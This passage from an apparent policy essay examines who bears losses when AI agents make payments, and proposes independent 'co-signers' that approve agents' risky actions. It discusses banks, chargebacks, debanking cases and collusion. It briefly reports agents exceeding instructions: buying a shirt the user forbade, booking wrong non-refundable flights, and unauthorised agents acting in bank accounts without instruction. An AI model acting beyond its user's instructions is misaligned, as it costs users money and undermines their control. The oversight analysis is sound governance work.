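1. The cardholder complains to the issuing bank, often within 120 days.
2. The bank chooses a reason from the network's list, such as fraud, a wrong amount, or goods that never arrived. It takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant.
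3. The merchant can accept this or send evidence, such as proof of delivery.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

The rules also assign fraud losses in advance. The merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase. If the issuing bank has verified the customer itself, for example through a fingerprint check in its app, the loss generally moves to that bank. A co-signer's contract could copy this principle by making the co-signer liable for the loss when a check it has taken over fails.

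A card payment can be reversed even if the merchant has disappeared, because the merchant's bank must then cover the chargeback. The bank therefore has a strong reason to investigate merchants before accepting them and to hold back some of their takings. To steal $240,000 by card, the fraudster would first have to pass such a bank's checks.

Bank transfers usually have no such guarantee. The company's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the $240,000, but the receiving bank may owe nothing if the fraudster has already emptied the account.

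Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster tricked into making a domestic transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, so the $240,000 payment would be well over it. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A rule like this can give the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its customers, even when the transfer is hard to reverse.

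### The chip-card liability shift

The best-known rule for shifting card losses from one party to another came with chip cards. Older cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which a thief could copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copied details are useless at a terminal that reads the chip. But American merchants had little reason to buy these terminals, because issuing banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops.

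In August 2011, Visa announced that it would change this on 1 October 2015, and the other large networks adopted the same date. From then on, the loss from a counterfeit card fell on whichever side had failed to adopt the chip:

| The genuine card | The merchant's terminal | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has a chip | Can't read chips | The merchant's bank, which normally passes it to the merchant |
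| Has a chip | Reads chips | The issuing bank |
| Has only a stripe | Either kind | The issuing bank |

Petrol stations got more time because replacing card readers in pumps is expensive. Their deadline moved from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

According to Visa, American merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in 2019. At merchants that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

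Visa's figure doesn't count fraud that moved elsewhere. The Federal Reserve found that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, but fraud on remote payments, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to about $4.6 billion, so the total increased. The chip didn't cause all of the rise in remote fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway, but it did give thieves a reason to switch to remote payments, where nobody checked the chip.

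A similar rule for AI agents could assign the loss to the company if it had refused to use a co-signer, and to the bank if the bank paid without a required signature. Both facts are easy to check in the bank's records, just as a terminal's records show whether it read the chip. Fraudsters would then look for payments that need no co-signature, much as card thieves moved online.

Visa could also impose its rule on banks and merchants because both needed the network. No single body has that power over everything an agent can do.

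### Which agent actions are like card payments

Buying a printer is a good fit for the card model, but many other actions aren't:

| Agent's action | Is the loss limited? | Can someone reverse it? | Does a rule say who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a printer by card | Yes, to the price | Often, through a return or chargeback | Yes, for fraud and for the merchant's failures |
| Books a non-refundable flight for the wrong weekend | Mostly, to the fare | Rarely | Not for the agent's mistake |
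| Sends $240,000 to a fraudster | Yes, but it is large | Only if the bank acts before the money is gone | Partly, and usually against the company |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | No, because later payments follow | Yes, until the next payment | No |
| Deletes a live database | No | Only with a good backup | Whatever the contracts provide |
| Publishes customers' private data | No | No | Partly, through privacy law |

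For the actions in the lower rows, paying for mistakes afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing them. A co-signer that misses as many harmful deletions as a card bank misses frauds could allow far more damage, even if its error rate looks acceptable.

### Signed instructions for shopping agents

Several companies have extended card payments to AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, defines "mandates", which are signed records of what a user asked for and approved. In the original design, a user who is present signs the exact basket of goods after the merchant has signed it. A user who will be away signs instructions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent can buy anything that meets them. A separate mandate shows the network and the issuing bank that an agent is involved.

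These signatures are evidence for a later dispute, but they don't determine who pays. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All these records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

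The cause may be an access permission that the user granted weeks ago and that still works at the checkout, even though today's instruction forbids buying. Luitel proposes that the user approve a structured version of each task. The provider would sign it, the other companies could verify it, and each action would be checked against it beforehand. A retailer or payment service could then refuse the order for the shirt. That would be close to co-signing, though the check would depend on the provider translating the instruction correctly.

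### Which errors the companies cover

Visa announced in June 2026 that ChatGPT's agents would be able to pay with linked Visa cards. Users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, while Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. The companies said the same system could eventually pay business invoices.

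In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said disputes would depend on essentially the usual questions of whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged that both answers could be yes and there could still be a problem because "something happened in the middle." Visa is changing the data it collects to prevent such cases, but Forestell didn't say who would pay when they occur.

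OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, initially for American subscribers to its Pro plan. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a purchase in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one, and the wallet keeps a record of what the user approved.

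This gives each purchase two approvals, one from the user, who sees the goods, and one from the issuing bank, which sees the payment. Only the bank is independent, because the user also operates the agent.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that cards will keep their existing protections for "eligible disputes". OpenAI's example is a defective item, which is the merchant's failure. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a new section of OpenAI's terms covers payments and makes users responsible for their agents' actions. If the agent picks the wrong printer and the user approves the purchase without noticing, the user will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

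American Express promises cardholders the most. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a system in which cardholders enrol, set spending limits and choose merchants for their agents. The system comes with Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to purchases that agents make. The article doesn't list the errors this protection covers. Cardholders need to know whether American Express would refund a purchase that stayed within their limits but wasn't what they asked for.

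| Arrangement | Who sets the limits or approves | Errors with a stated remedy | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs a basket or instructions | None; it provides evidence | Who pays |
| Visa with OpenAI | The user sets limits and approval steps | The customer didn't intend the purchase, or the merchant processed it wrongly | Errors by the agent in between |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user approves each purchase | Eligible disputes with the merchant, such as a defective item | A bad purchase that the user approved |
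| American Express | The cardholder sets limits for the agent | Purchases by agents, in general terms | Which of the agent's mistakes count |

### Should a person approve every purchase?

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues that the wallet's approval step won't last and shouldn't. Wagman thinks an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. But once people approve instructions instead of purchases, payment systems can no longer assume that a person wanted a particular payment.

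In Wagman's example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so none of the usual grounds for a dispute clearly applies. A signature can prove that the agent had authority to spend, but not that it understood the user or acted in the user's interest.

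Wagman wants three changes:

- **Fuller instructions.** A mandate should include the user's priorities and the conditions for asking again, as well as a price limit.
- **A rule on losses.** It should be settled in advance, for example by placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.
- **A duty of loyalty.** The agent's provider should have to disclose payments from merchants and serve the user's interests.

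The last of these isn't urgent for ChatGPT Wallet, since OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. But OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% before it was retired in March. A co-signer that earned a commission on approved purchases would have the same conflict of interest.

In the holiday example, asking the user to approve the flight dates before paying would give them a fair chance of noticing the wrong weekend, and they could cancel at no cost. Bank of America believes that a person should approve money leaving an account, and it is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

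The banks have other reasons to prefer friction. Albu also reports that American lenders have warned regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-interest products. Visa, by contrast, earns more when people buy more.

Evidence from programming agents supports part of Wagman's case. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught few of the dangerous commands, and even fewer after dozens of requests. Forestell expects that after users have approved a thousand purchases, their agent will offer to stop checking with them, and many users will accept.

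However, the same evidence suggests that people pay more attention when requests are rare and important. Wagman's own example of a good instruction, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", still requires approval for the purchases where it matters most. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which purchases need approval. The earlier criteria for co-signed actions, such as irreversibility and novelty, would work for shopping too.

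If users stop approving ordinary purchases, an outside co-signer could do some of the checking for them. With a copy of the user's signed instructions, it could compare the flight dates with the requested weekend and refuse any non-refundable booking. It would have difficulty judging whether the hotel was close enough to the beach unless the user had specified a distance.

### Who gets the loss when nobody has agreed a rule

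Wagman thinks private standards work well for identity and payment messages but badly for liability, because each company writing them would prefer someone else to pay. The chip rule, which the card networks wrote, is a partial exception. But it divided losses among businesses, and American law already limited cardholders' losses. With agents, companies are trying to leave more of the loss with the customer.

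*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises an 18 November TechCrunch report on changes to several banks' terms. Citi's online agreement now makes customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, even if someone hacks the tool or it leaks their login. PNC changed its terms the same day, and Citizens emailed customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. The banks say they won't reverse payments that such tools start, even mistaken ones. Collins (2026) reports the same message in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

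Citi customers can use the bank's own AI agents without taking on the extra liability. This exemption is somewhat reasonable because the bank can supervise its own software, but it also gives customers a reason to avoid competitors' agents.

Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to accounts, so its new terms cover access that it already forbids. But Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios report that major banks were finding unauthorised agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents appeared to attempt actions without the user's instructions.

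A New York enforcement attorney took the opposite view from the banks at an industry conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider is often the party best able to prevent that kind of mistake, so Wagman's test would often assign the loss to the provider too.

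### What Regulation E leaves uncertain

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft, and rises if they report it later. The law behind the regulation bars customers from waiving these rights by contract, so Citi's terms protect the bank only where a transfer counts as authorised.

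Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, asks what happens if an agent uses a customer's debit card to order 260 chicken nuggets. Lande, a lawyer who writes for banks, doesn't think the answer is clear. Several parts of the regulation are hard to apply:

- **Who made the transfer.** If customers give their card or login to another person, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organisation. A court could treat the agent's provider as that person, or treat the agent as a tool that the customer was using.
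- **Whether the customer benefited.** A transfer is unauthorised only if the customer got no benefit from it. Someone who received the nuggets may have trouble showing that.
- **What counts as an incorrect transfer.** The regulation also covers incorrect transfers, but a bank that did exactly what the agent requested will argue that it made no error.
- **What happens after a hack.** The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the customer's card or login by fraud or robbery. The customer can argue that a hacker did just that, and the bank can answer that the customer chose to give the login to the agent.

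Of these, the hacked customer seems to have the best case against Citi's terms. Financial services lawyers expect lawsuits over agents' transactions, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Credit cards come under a different law, which limits consumers' liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets them dispute charges for goods that never arrived. A consumer whose agent shops online is therefore usually safer with a credit card than a debit card.

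Regulation E wouldn't help the company with the $240,000 invoice, because it covers only personal accounts. American states have a separate law for business transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under it, a business may have to bear the loss from even an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A business that turns down such a procedure and agrees in writing to a weaker one it chose may also have to bear the loss.

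Article 4A is already a kind of liability shift, and the agreed procedure could include a co-signature. The company would then have a strong argument against its bank if the bank paid without the signature. If the co-signer had signed, the company would have to seek recovery under the co-signer's contract instead.

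## When a few co-signers can block everyone

Once the bank refuses unsigned payments, the company needs a co-signer willing to work for it. Losing one is an inconvenience if forty firms offer the service, but if only two do and both turn the company away, it can't pay a new supplier.

### Why there may be only a few

Independent co-signing of agents' actions is too new to have market shares, but some older businesses that sell approval are very concentrated. By the SEC's count, three agencies issue about 95% of the credit ratings outstanding in the United States. In a 2024 antitrust suit, the US Justice Department alleged that Visa's network carries more than 60% of American debit card payments.

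Fixed costs are one reason to expect co-signing to concentrate in a few firms. A co-signer needs secure key storage, round-the-clock staff, audits and insurance before it signs anything. Suppose these cost $5 million a year and a person's review costs another $200, both invented figures. A firm with 10,000 reviews a year spends $700 on each, one with 100,000 spends $250, and one with a million spends $205, so most of the savings come by 100,000 reviews. If software does the review for ten cents, the total cost per review keeps falling at much larger volumes, from $5.10 at a million reviews to 15 cents at a hundred million. Automated co-signing therefore seems more likely to end up with a few very large firms than co-signing by staff who telephone suppliers.

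Each bank also has to enrol each co-signer's key and test the connection. Fifty banks and 20 co-signers would need 1,000 of these connections, so banks will probably accept only the largest few co-signers, and companies will choose from those. A large co-signer also sees more fraud. If it learns that an account received money stolen from one client, it can refuse to sign payments to that account from all its other clients.

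Strict rules can also reduce the number of firms. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its requirements for the notified bodies that approve medical devices. More than 50 had worked under the old rules, but only about 20 had qualified under the new ones by the time they took effect in May 2021. The EU later gave manufacturers years of extra time, partly because too few notified bodies were available to handle the work.

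The figures are for ratings, debit cards and medical devices, so we can only infer that co-signing will develop the same way. That inference is weaker if people do most of the checking.

### Four kinds of power

| What the co-signer does | Effect on the company | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one action | The $240,000 payment stops, but others continue | Supply the missing evidence |
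| Excludes an operator | The bank refuses every payment that needs a signature | Find another co-signer that the bank accepts |
| Sets terms for a whole trade | The company must change its business to get signatures | Comply or leave the trade |
| Has an outage | Nobody's payments go out until the system works again | Wait, or use an emergency route |

The company can often resolve a single refusal by finding a purchase order or calling the supplier. The other three powers are harder to counter, and payment companies have tested each of them in practice.

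### WikiLeaks and its card payments

WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in November 2010. Within about ten days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling its donations. American Express also stopped processing payments, according to Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013). Mastercard cited its rule against facilitating illegal acts, and PayPal cited a similar policy, although no court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything. The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa* reports that WikiLeaks said the blockade cut its revenue by 95 percent.

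DataCell, an Icelandic data-hosting company that collected the donations, signed a contract in June 2011 with Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard. Valitor tested, certified and opened the payment gateway, then promptly closed it, according to Finextra. A Reykjavik court ordered Valitor to reopen it in July 2012, and Valitor appealed.

Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order on 24 April 2013. It called the refusal "baseless" and gave Valitor 15 days to comply or pay 800,000 kronur (about $6,800) a day, according to American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. The Green Sheet reported that the court found Valitor had known what the gateway was for when it signed the contract, and saw no evidence that accepting the donations was illegal.

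DataCell won because it had a contract. The ruling bound only Valitor, and it came 22 months after the contract was signed. In April 2019, a district court ordered Valitor to pay about 1.2 billion kronur, or $10 million, according to Cyberianz (2019), a blog that relayed Icelandic press reports. Valitor planned to appeal that order too. An operator should therefore want a contract that requires several months' notice before a co-signer withdraws, because a court may not enforce the contract until long after the next payroll is due.

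### Operation Choke Point

Lawyers at the US Justice Department proposed Operation Choke Point in November 2012. They wanted to stop fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks and payment processors that gave those merchants access to customers' accounts. The department issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013.

Members of Congress suspected that another aim was to cut off lawful businesses such as payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included payday lenders and sellers of guns and tobacco.

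Official investigators disagreed about what had happened. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) concluded that the FDIC had explicitly intended its list to influence banks. The FDIC's inspector general, in *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, and called the agency's part in the operation "inconsequential". American Banker reported that a Justice Department review also found no evidence of improper pressure on lawful businesses.

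But the inspector general did find that FDIC staff had pressed banks not to serve payday lenders, often by "moral suasion", meaning informal persuasion without an order. In two letters, the staff's main stated concern was reputation risk, the danger that a customer would make the bank look bad.

The audit also describes an FDIC campaign against three banks that lent money to people awaiting tax refunds. To get evidence against one of them, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners to 250 tax preparers in 36 states, unannounced and all at once. By April 2012, all three banks had stopped making the loans. The inspector general thought the FDIC had the legal authority to do this but questioned how the agency had used that authority.

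Payday lenders sued, and they settled in May 2019. The FDIC admitted that some employees had not followed its policies on payday lenders, according to Manatt's *Operation Choke Point Lawsuit Comes to an End*. Morgan Lewis (2019) noted that the FDIC's existing guidance stayed in force, including its earlier move away from the merchant list.

Officials who wanted to stop a lawful activity by AI agents could use the same method on co-signers. They could get co-signers to refuse to sign for a whole industry with a few phone calls, and the affected companies might never learn who had called.

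### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

On 11 July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published a letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies. It asked them to stop serving game stores that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse, 404 Media reported. Four days later Steam, the dominant store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". Developers selling games there now had to meet the standards of Steam's payment processors and banks, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*.

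On 23 July itch.io, a much smaller store, hid all its adult content from browsing and search. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io said it acted without notice to protect its ability to take payments for every creator. Steam could remove particular games because it approves each product page before publication, but anyone can publish on itch.io, which had over 2 million pages and didn't trust their labels. Itch.io also said a company of its size had "limited ability" to resist.

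Within about a week, itch.io started listing free adult games again, but it planned to restore paid ones much more slowly, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025). It stopped using the payment processor Stripe for adult content and looked for other processors that would accept it.

The companies gave different accounts of who was responsible:

- **Mastercard** denied having evaluated any game or required any restriction. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), it said that it allowed all lawful purchases but required merchants to prevent unlawful ones.
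- **Valve**, which owns Steam, told GamingOnLinux (2025) that Mastercard had not communicated with it directly, despite its request. Valve said it had told the processors that it tried to sell only lawful games, and that they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. The rule covers sales that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill.
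- **Stripe** says on its website that it must follow its financial partners' rules, and so turns away some businesses "even if we might desire to do so", according to American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*.

All three accounts could be true. Mastercard may have ordered nothing, while processors protected themselves against a vague rule that Mastercard might later enforce. A developer whose game disappeared would then have had nobody to appeal to. A co-signer that refuses should therefore name the firm that made the decision and the rule it applied.

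Creators can also lose payment access for a long time. Matsumoto (2026) reports on the Japanese site Game Spark that the makers of *Loop Train*, a Japanese adult game, told lawmakers in October 2026 that they had once been unable to receive money from overseas sales for about 18 months. Creators can still owe tax on money they haven't been able to receive.

### The 2025 order on fair banking

President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), an executive order, on 7 August 2025. Its stated reason was that financial companies had shut out people and businesses because of political or religious beliefs or lawful activities. It told bank regulators to stop using reputation risk in their supervision, and to look for and penalise unlawful exclusion. It didn't give excluded customers a right to sue. Several things followed:

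- In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings on the nine largest. The OCC (2025) found that they had restricted lawful sectors such as coal, guns, private prisons and adult entertainment, often because of how serving them might look.
- On 26 March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission warned Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe that denying service for political or religious reasons could lead to an investigation.
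- On 9 June 2026, a rule took effect that stops the OCC and the FDIC from criticising banks over reputation risk or encouraging them to drop customers over their political views. The agencies argued in the Federal Register (2026) that nobody could measure this risk reliably, so examiners' personal opinions could decide the outcome. The rule puts no obligations on the banks, as the FDIC (2026) points out.
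- On 14 October 2026, the OCC published its full report, covering decisions from 2020 to September 2025.

Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes some of the report's cases. Capital One declined to serve abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from the bank's records. But the OCC couldn't determine how common such refusals were, and not every case showed that politics was the cause. For example, TD Bank had raised concerns about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it didn't qualify.

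JPMorgan replied that its policies forbid political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious. Other banks referred questions to their trade group, which said it supported efforts against discrimination.

The order reversed the earlier pressure from regulators, and it was political too. Trump himself is suing JPMorgan for closing his accounts, which he says it did for political reasons. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe banks as caught between obeying today's regulators and later being punished by the same agencies for it. A co-signer would be in the same position if officials could tell it informally which clients to avoid.

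### Ten hours of failed card payments

On 1 June 2018, part of a network switch failed in one of Visa's European data centres, and the fault kept the backup switch from taking over. Visa told the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 5.2 million of 51.2 million attempted payments failed over roughly ten hours. During the two worst periods, which lasted an hour in total, 35% failed.

Many shoppers could use cash or another network's card, but a company whose bank accepts only one co-signer would have no alternative, and neither would that co-signer's other clients. Visa's backup didn't help because it would have taken over only if the faulty equipment had failed completely. This is a good reason for the bank to enrol a second co-signer with separate systems instead of relying on the first firm's backup.

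### Why refusing is safer than signing

A co-signer may have to pay for a fraud it approves, but it usually pays nothing for refusing a good payment. Suppose again that a harmful action causes $1,000,000 of damage and the co-signer has to pay $200,000 of it. If it earns its $300 fee only when it signs, signing loses money on average whenever the chance of harm is above 0.15% ($300 / $200,000).

If a good payment is worth $20,000 to the company and its supplier, society benefits from signing as long as the chance of harm is below about 2%. But the co-signer does better by refusing any payment whose chance of harm is between 0.15% and 2%. If it collects the fee whether or not it signs, it has even less reason to sign.

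Competition limits this caution, because a company can leave a co-signer that refuses too many payments. When there are few co-signers, the contract has to do more to discourage excessive refusals. In this example, a charge of about $3,700 for each good payment refused would move the co-signer's break-even point to 2%. Somebody would have to establish afterwards that the payment was good, which is fairly easy for an invoice for goods but difficult for a consulting fee that might be a bribe.

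The same imbalance may explain how the processors behaved over adult games. They earned a small fee on each sale, but a dispute with a card network could have threatened their whole business.

### What a large co-signer learns about its clients

A co-signer that reviews payments for most of an industry can see the prices that competing firms pay and when a firm starts buying something new. A first payment to a takeover lawyer might reveal a deal weeks before its announcement. The co-signer could trade on the information, sell it or pass it to an affiliate. The European Commission objected to something similar at Amazon, which could use data from independent sellers to guide its own retail business. In December 2022, Amazon committed not to use the sellers' non-public data this way.

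Governments may want the records too. Trump's order accuses federal officials of suggesting that banks flag customers, without specific evidence of a crime, for shopping at the outdoor stores Cabela's and Bass Pro Shop or for making payments that included words such as "MAGA". Copies of purchase contracts and agents' logs would reveal far more than card records.

The contract can restrict the co-signer to the documents each check needs, ban other uses of them and require it to delete them after a set time. But the co-signer needs to keep its records for as long as someone can sue it over an approval. A complete ban on sharing would also stop it from warning clients about a fraud that involved another client. The contract could allow it to share only the account numbers from confirmed frauds.

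### Several interchangeable co-signers

A bank could accept a signature from any of several co-signers. American lawmakers have proposed a similar rule for credit cards. The Credit Card Competition Act would require cards from major banks to support at least two networks, and the White House urged Congress to pass it in October, according to PYMNTS's *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition Act* (2026).

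The drawback is that a thief who controls the agent can try again after a refusal. If two co-signers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, at least one of them will approve 19% of harmful actions. The second firm should therefore see any refusal by the first, as with an emergency co-signer. Operators might also choose the most lenient firm.

Extra co-signers protect well against outages but less well against exclusion. WikiLeaks lost Visa, Mastercard, American Express and PayPal at about the same time, and itch.io was waiting for decisions from both Stripe and PayPal. More firms help an unpopular client only if at least one can withstand the pressure on the others.

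### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

The OCC found that the nine banks largely lacked clear, measurable standards for judging reputation risk. Co-signers could publish their standards, but publishing a rule isn't enough if it leaves everything to the signer's discretion, as Mastercard's does. A better rule would allow refusal when the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's, or when the supplier hasn't confirmed the account by telephone.

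Detailed rules also help criminals prepare. Co-signers could publish their grounds for refusal and give the exact warning signs only to a supervisor. They would still face some arguments over wording. When itch.io added a list of prohibited themes to its policy, it acknowledged that people could dispute many of them, but thought more information was better than less.

A deadline stops a co-signer from blocking a payment by ignoring it. Because silence shouldn't count as approval, missing the deadline needs another consequence, such as a refund of the fee and a right to go to the second co-signer. But if the deadline is too short, co-signers will skip phone calls or refuse anything they haven't finished checking. One working day, as suggested earlier, should be enough for most requests if the co-signer can extend it once for a stated reason.

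An appeal would need to take days, not the 22 months that DataCell waited. Appeals also give harmful requests a second chance. In the earlier example of 200 risky actions a day, the reviewer refuses about 7 harmful actions and 2 good ones. If every refusal were appealed to a second reviewer who was equally accurate and made independent errors, the appeals would release nearly all the good actions but also about 0.7 harmful ones a day. In practice, fewer harmful actions would get through, because a company won't appeal if it learns that someone has hijacked its agent. A fee that the co-signer refunds after a successful appeal would discourage hopeless attempts.

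### A duty to serve lawful customers

EU law gives legal residents the right to a basic bank account, although banks can refuse on grounds such as money laundering. Co-signers could have a similar duty to accept any lawful operator that meets published technical conditions, while keeping the right to refuse individual actions. In the US, the 2026 rule restricts only regulators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's push against discriminatory exclusion may test the limits of its authority, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

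This duty could force a co-signer to keep a client whose agents send many bad requests. If 5% of a client's requests were harmful instead of 0.5%, a careful co-signer with full liability would have to charge at least $5,200 a request instead of $700. The law would have to let co-signers charge riskier clients somewhat more, and a supervisor would have to check that a co-signer isn't using a very high price to get rid of an unpopular client.

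"Lawful" is also hard to apply. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify turning a customer away, but warns that banks can use them as a pretext. A duty to record the evidence behind each exclusion would make a false reason easier to detect. The excluded customer would also need a copy, because records can be altered, as JPMorgan's were.

### Separation from AI developers and payment networks

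A co-signer owned by an AI developer could approve that developer's agents more readily than a competitor's. Axios reported that Visa's agreement with OpenAI could eventually let OpenAI's coding agents buy more AI computing within the user's limits. If OpenAI were also the co-signer, it might be approving purchases from itself. An ownership limit like California's 5 percent rule for real estate developers and escrow companies would prevent this, and could also apply to payment networks.

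*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more thorough separation, in which independent branches write an agent's rules, carry out its work and review the result. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and all three branches depend on NetX's own blockchain, so whoever controls the blockchain could still have power over all of them.

Separation makes some reviews worse because a new independent firm lacks Visa's records of fraud across its network and an AI developer's knowledge of how its agents tend to fail. The firm could ask both companies for signed statements about a particular account or agent, but each review would then take a little longer and depend on another connection that can fail.

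### A public co-signer of last resort

A public body could review payments for operators that no private co-signer will accept, or for everyone during an outage. Payment companies are already asking for a different public alternative, direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment services, which would let them settle payments without a private intermediary. The Federal Reserve's 120-day deadline for reviewing such access passed in September without published conclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026).

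A public co-signer would attract the riskiest clients, so it would have to charge high fees or have taxpayers cover its losses. It would probably be slower than a private firm, and to cope with a large outage, it would have to pay for staff and computers it rarely used.

The greater danger is that the government would hold a veto directly. In Operation Choke Point, officials had to influence private banks, but the head of a public co-signer could tell its staff whom to refuse. A law would have to define which checks the co-signer may make, keep prosecutors and ministers out of individual cases, and allow quick appeals to a court. With those limits, a public co-signer might be worth having as an emergency service, but it would be a poor substitute for competing private co-signers.

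### Would a few large firms be easier to supervise?

Concentration, or having only a few co-signers, has some advantages. A supervisor could send planted invoices to three co-signers every month, inspect their key storage and read a sample of their refusals, but it would struggle to do this for 300. Large firms can also pay bigger claims and refuse an important client without going bankrupt. The OCC could review nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents partly because it looked at only nine banks. The Federal Trade Commission also relied on concentration when it told Visa and Mastercard to watch for unfair exclusion by their member banks.

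The OCC's review also shows how slow such supervision can be. Some of the refusals it covered were more than five years old when the report came out, and the OCC still couldn't measure how many there had been. Officials can also pressure all the co-signers more easily when there are fewer of them, and inspection can't supply an alternative when one has an outage.

A supervisor mainly needs a standard record of refusals and a standard set of tests, which it could require from twenty firms almost as easily as from three. Large co-signers' advantage in detecting fraud is harder to replace, but co-signers could share a list of accounts from confirmed frauds without merging. They would also need a quick way to correct the list, because a supplier listed by mistake would lose payments from every company at once.

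## Collusion and capture

The company in the running example chooses its co-signer and pays the fees. If the co-signer refuses the $240,000 payment, the company can give notice and hire another firm, perhaps a less strict one. If the company sends 1,000 requests a year and the co-signer makes a profit of $60 on each, that one refusal could cost the co-signer $600,000 in profit over ten years.

Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, between a reviewer and the party under review to pass what the reviewer should refuse. Capture is a gradual change by which a reviewer comes to serve the parties it reviews. In co-signing, either could develop in several ways:

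| Source of influence | Example | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | A director pays a reviewer to approve a payment | Money, a job offer or favours |
| Fear of losing a client | The co-signer remembers that its last refusal nearly ended the contract | Fewer refusals for large clients than for small ones |
| Gradual deference | After three years of genuine invoices, the reviewer takes the controller's word instead of phoning suppliers | Missing telephone records |
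| Common ownership | One investor owns both the co-signer and the agent's developer | Ownership records |
| A dependent regulator | The agency that supervises co-signers relies on their staff and data | Inspections that find only what the firms reported |

Bribery laws don't apply to a reviewer who has simply come to trust a client. Reviewers can also make the same honest mistake, which may look like collusion to an outsider.

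### What a supervisor can hide

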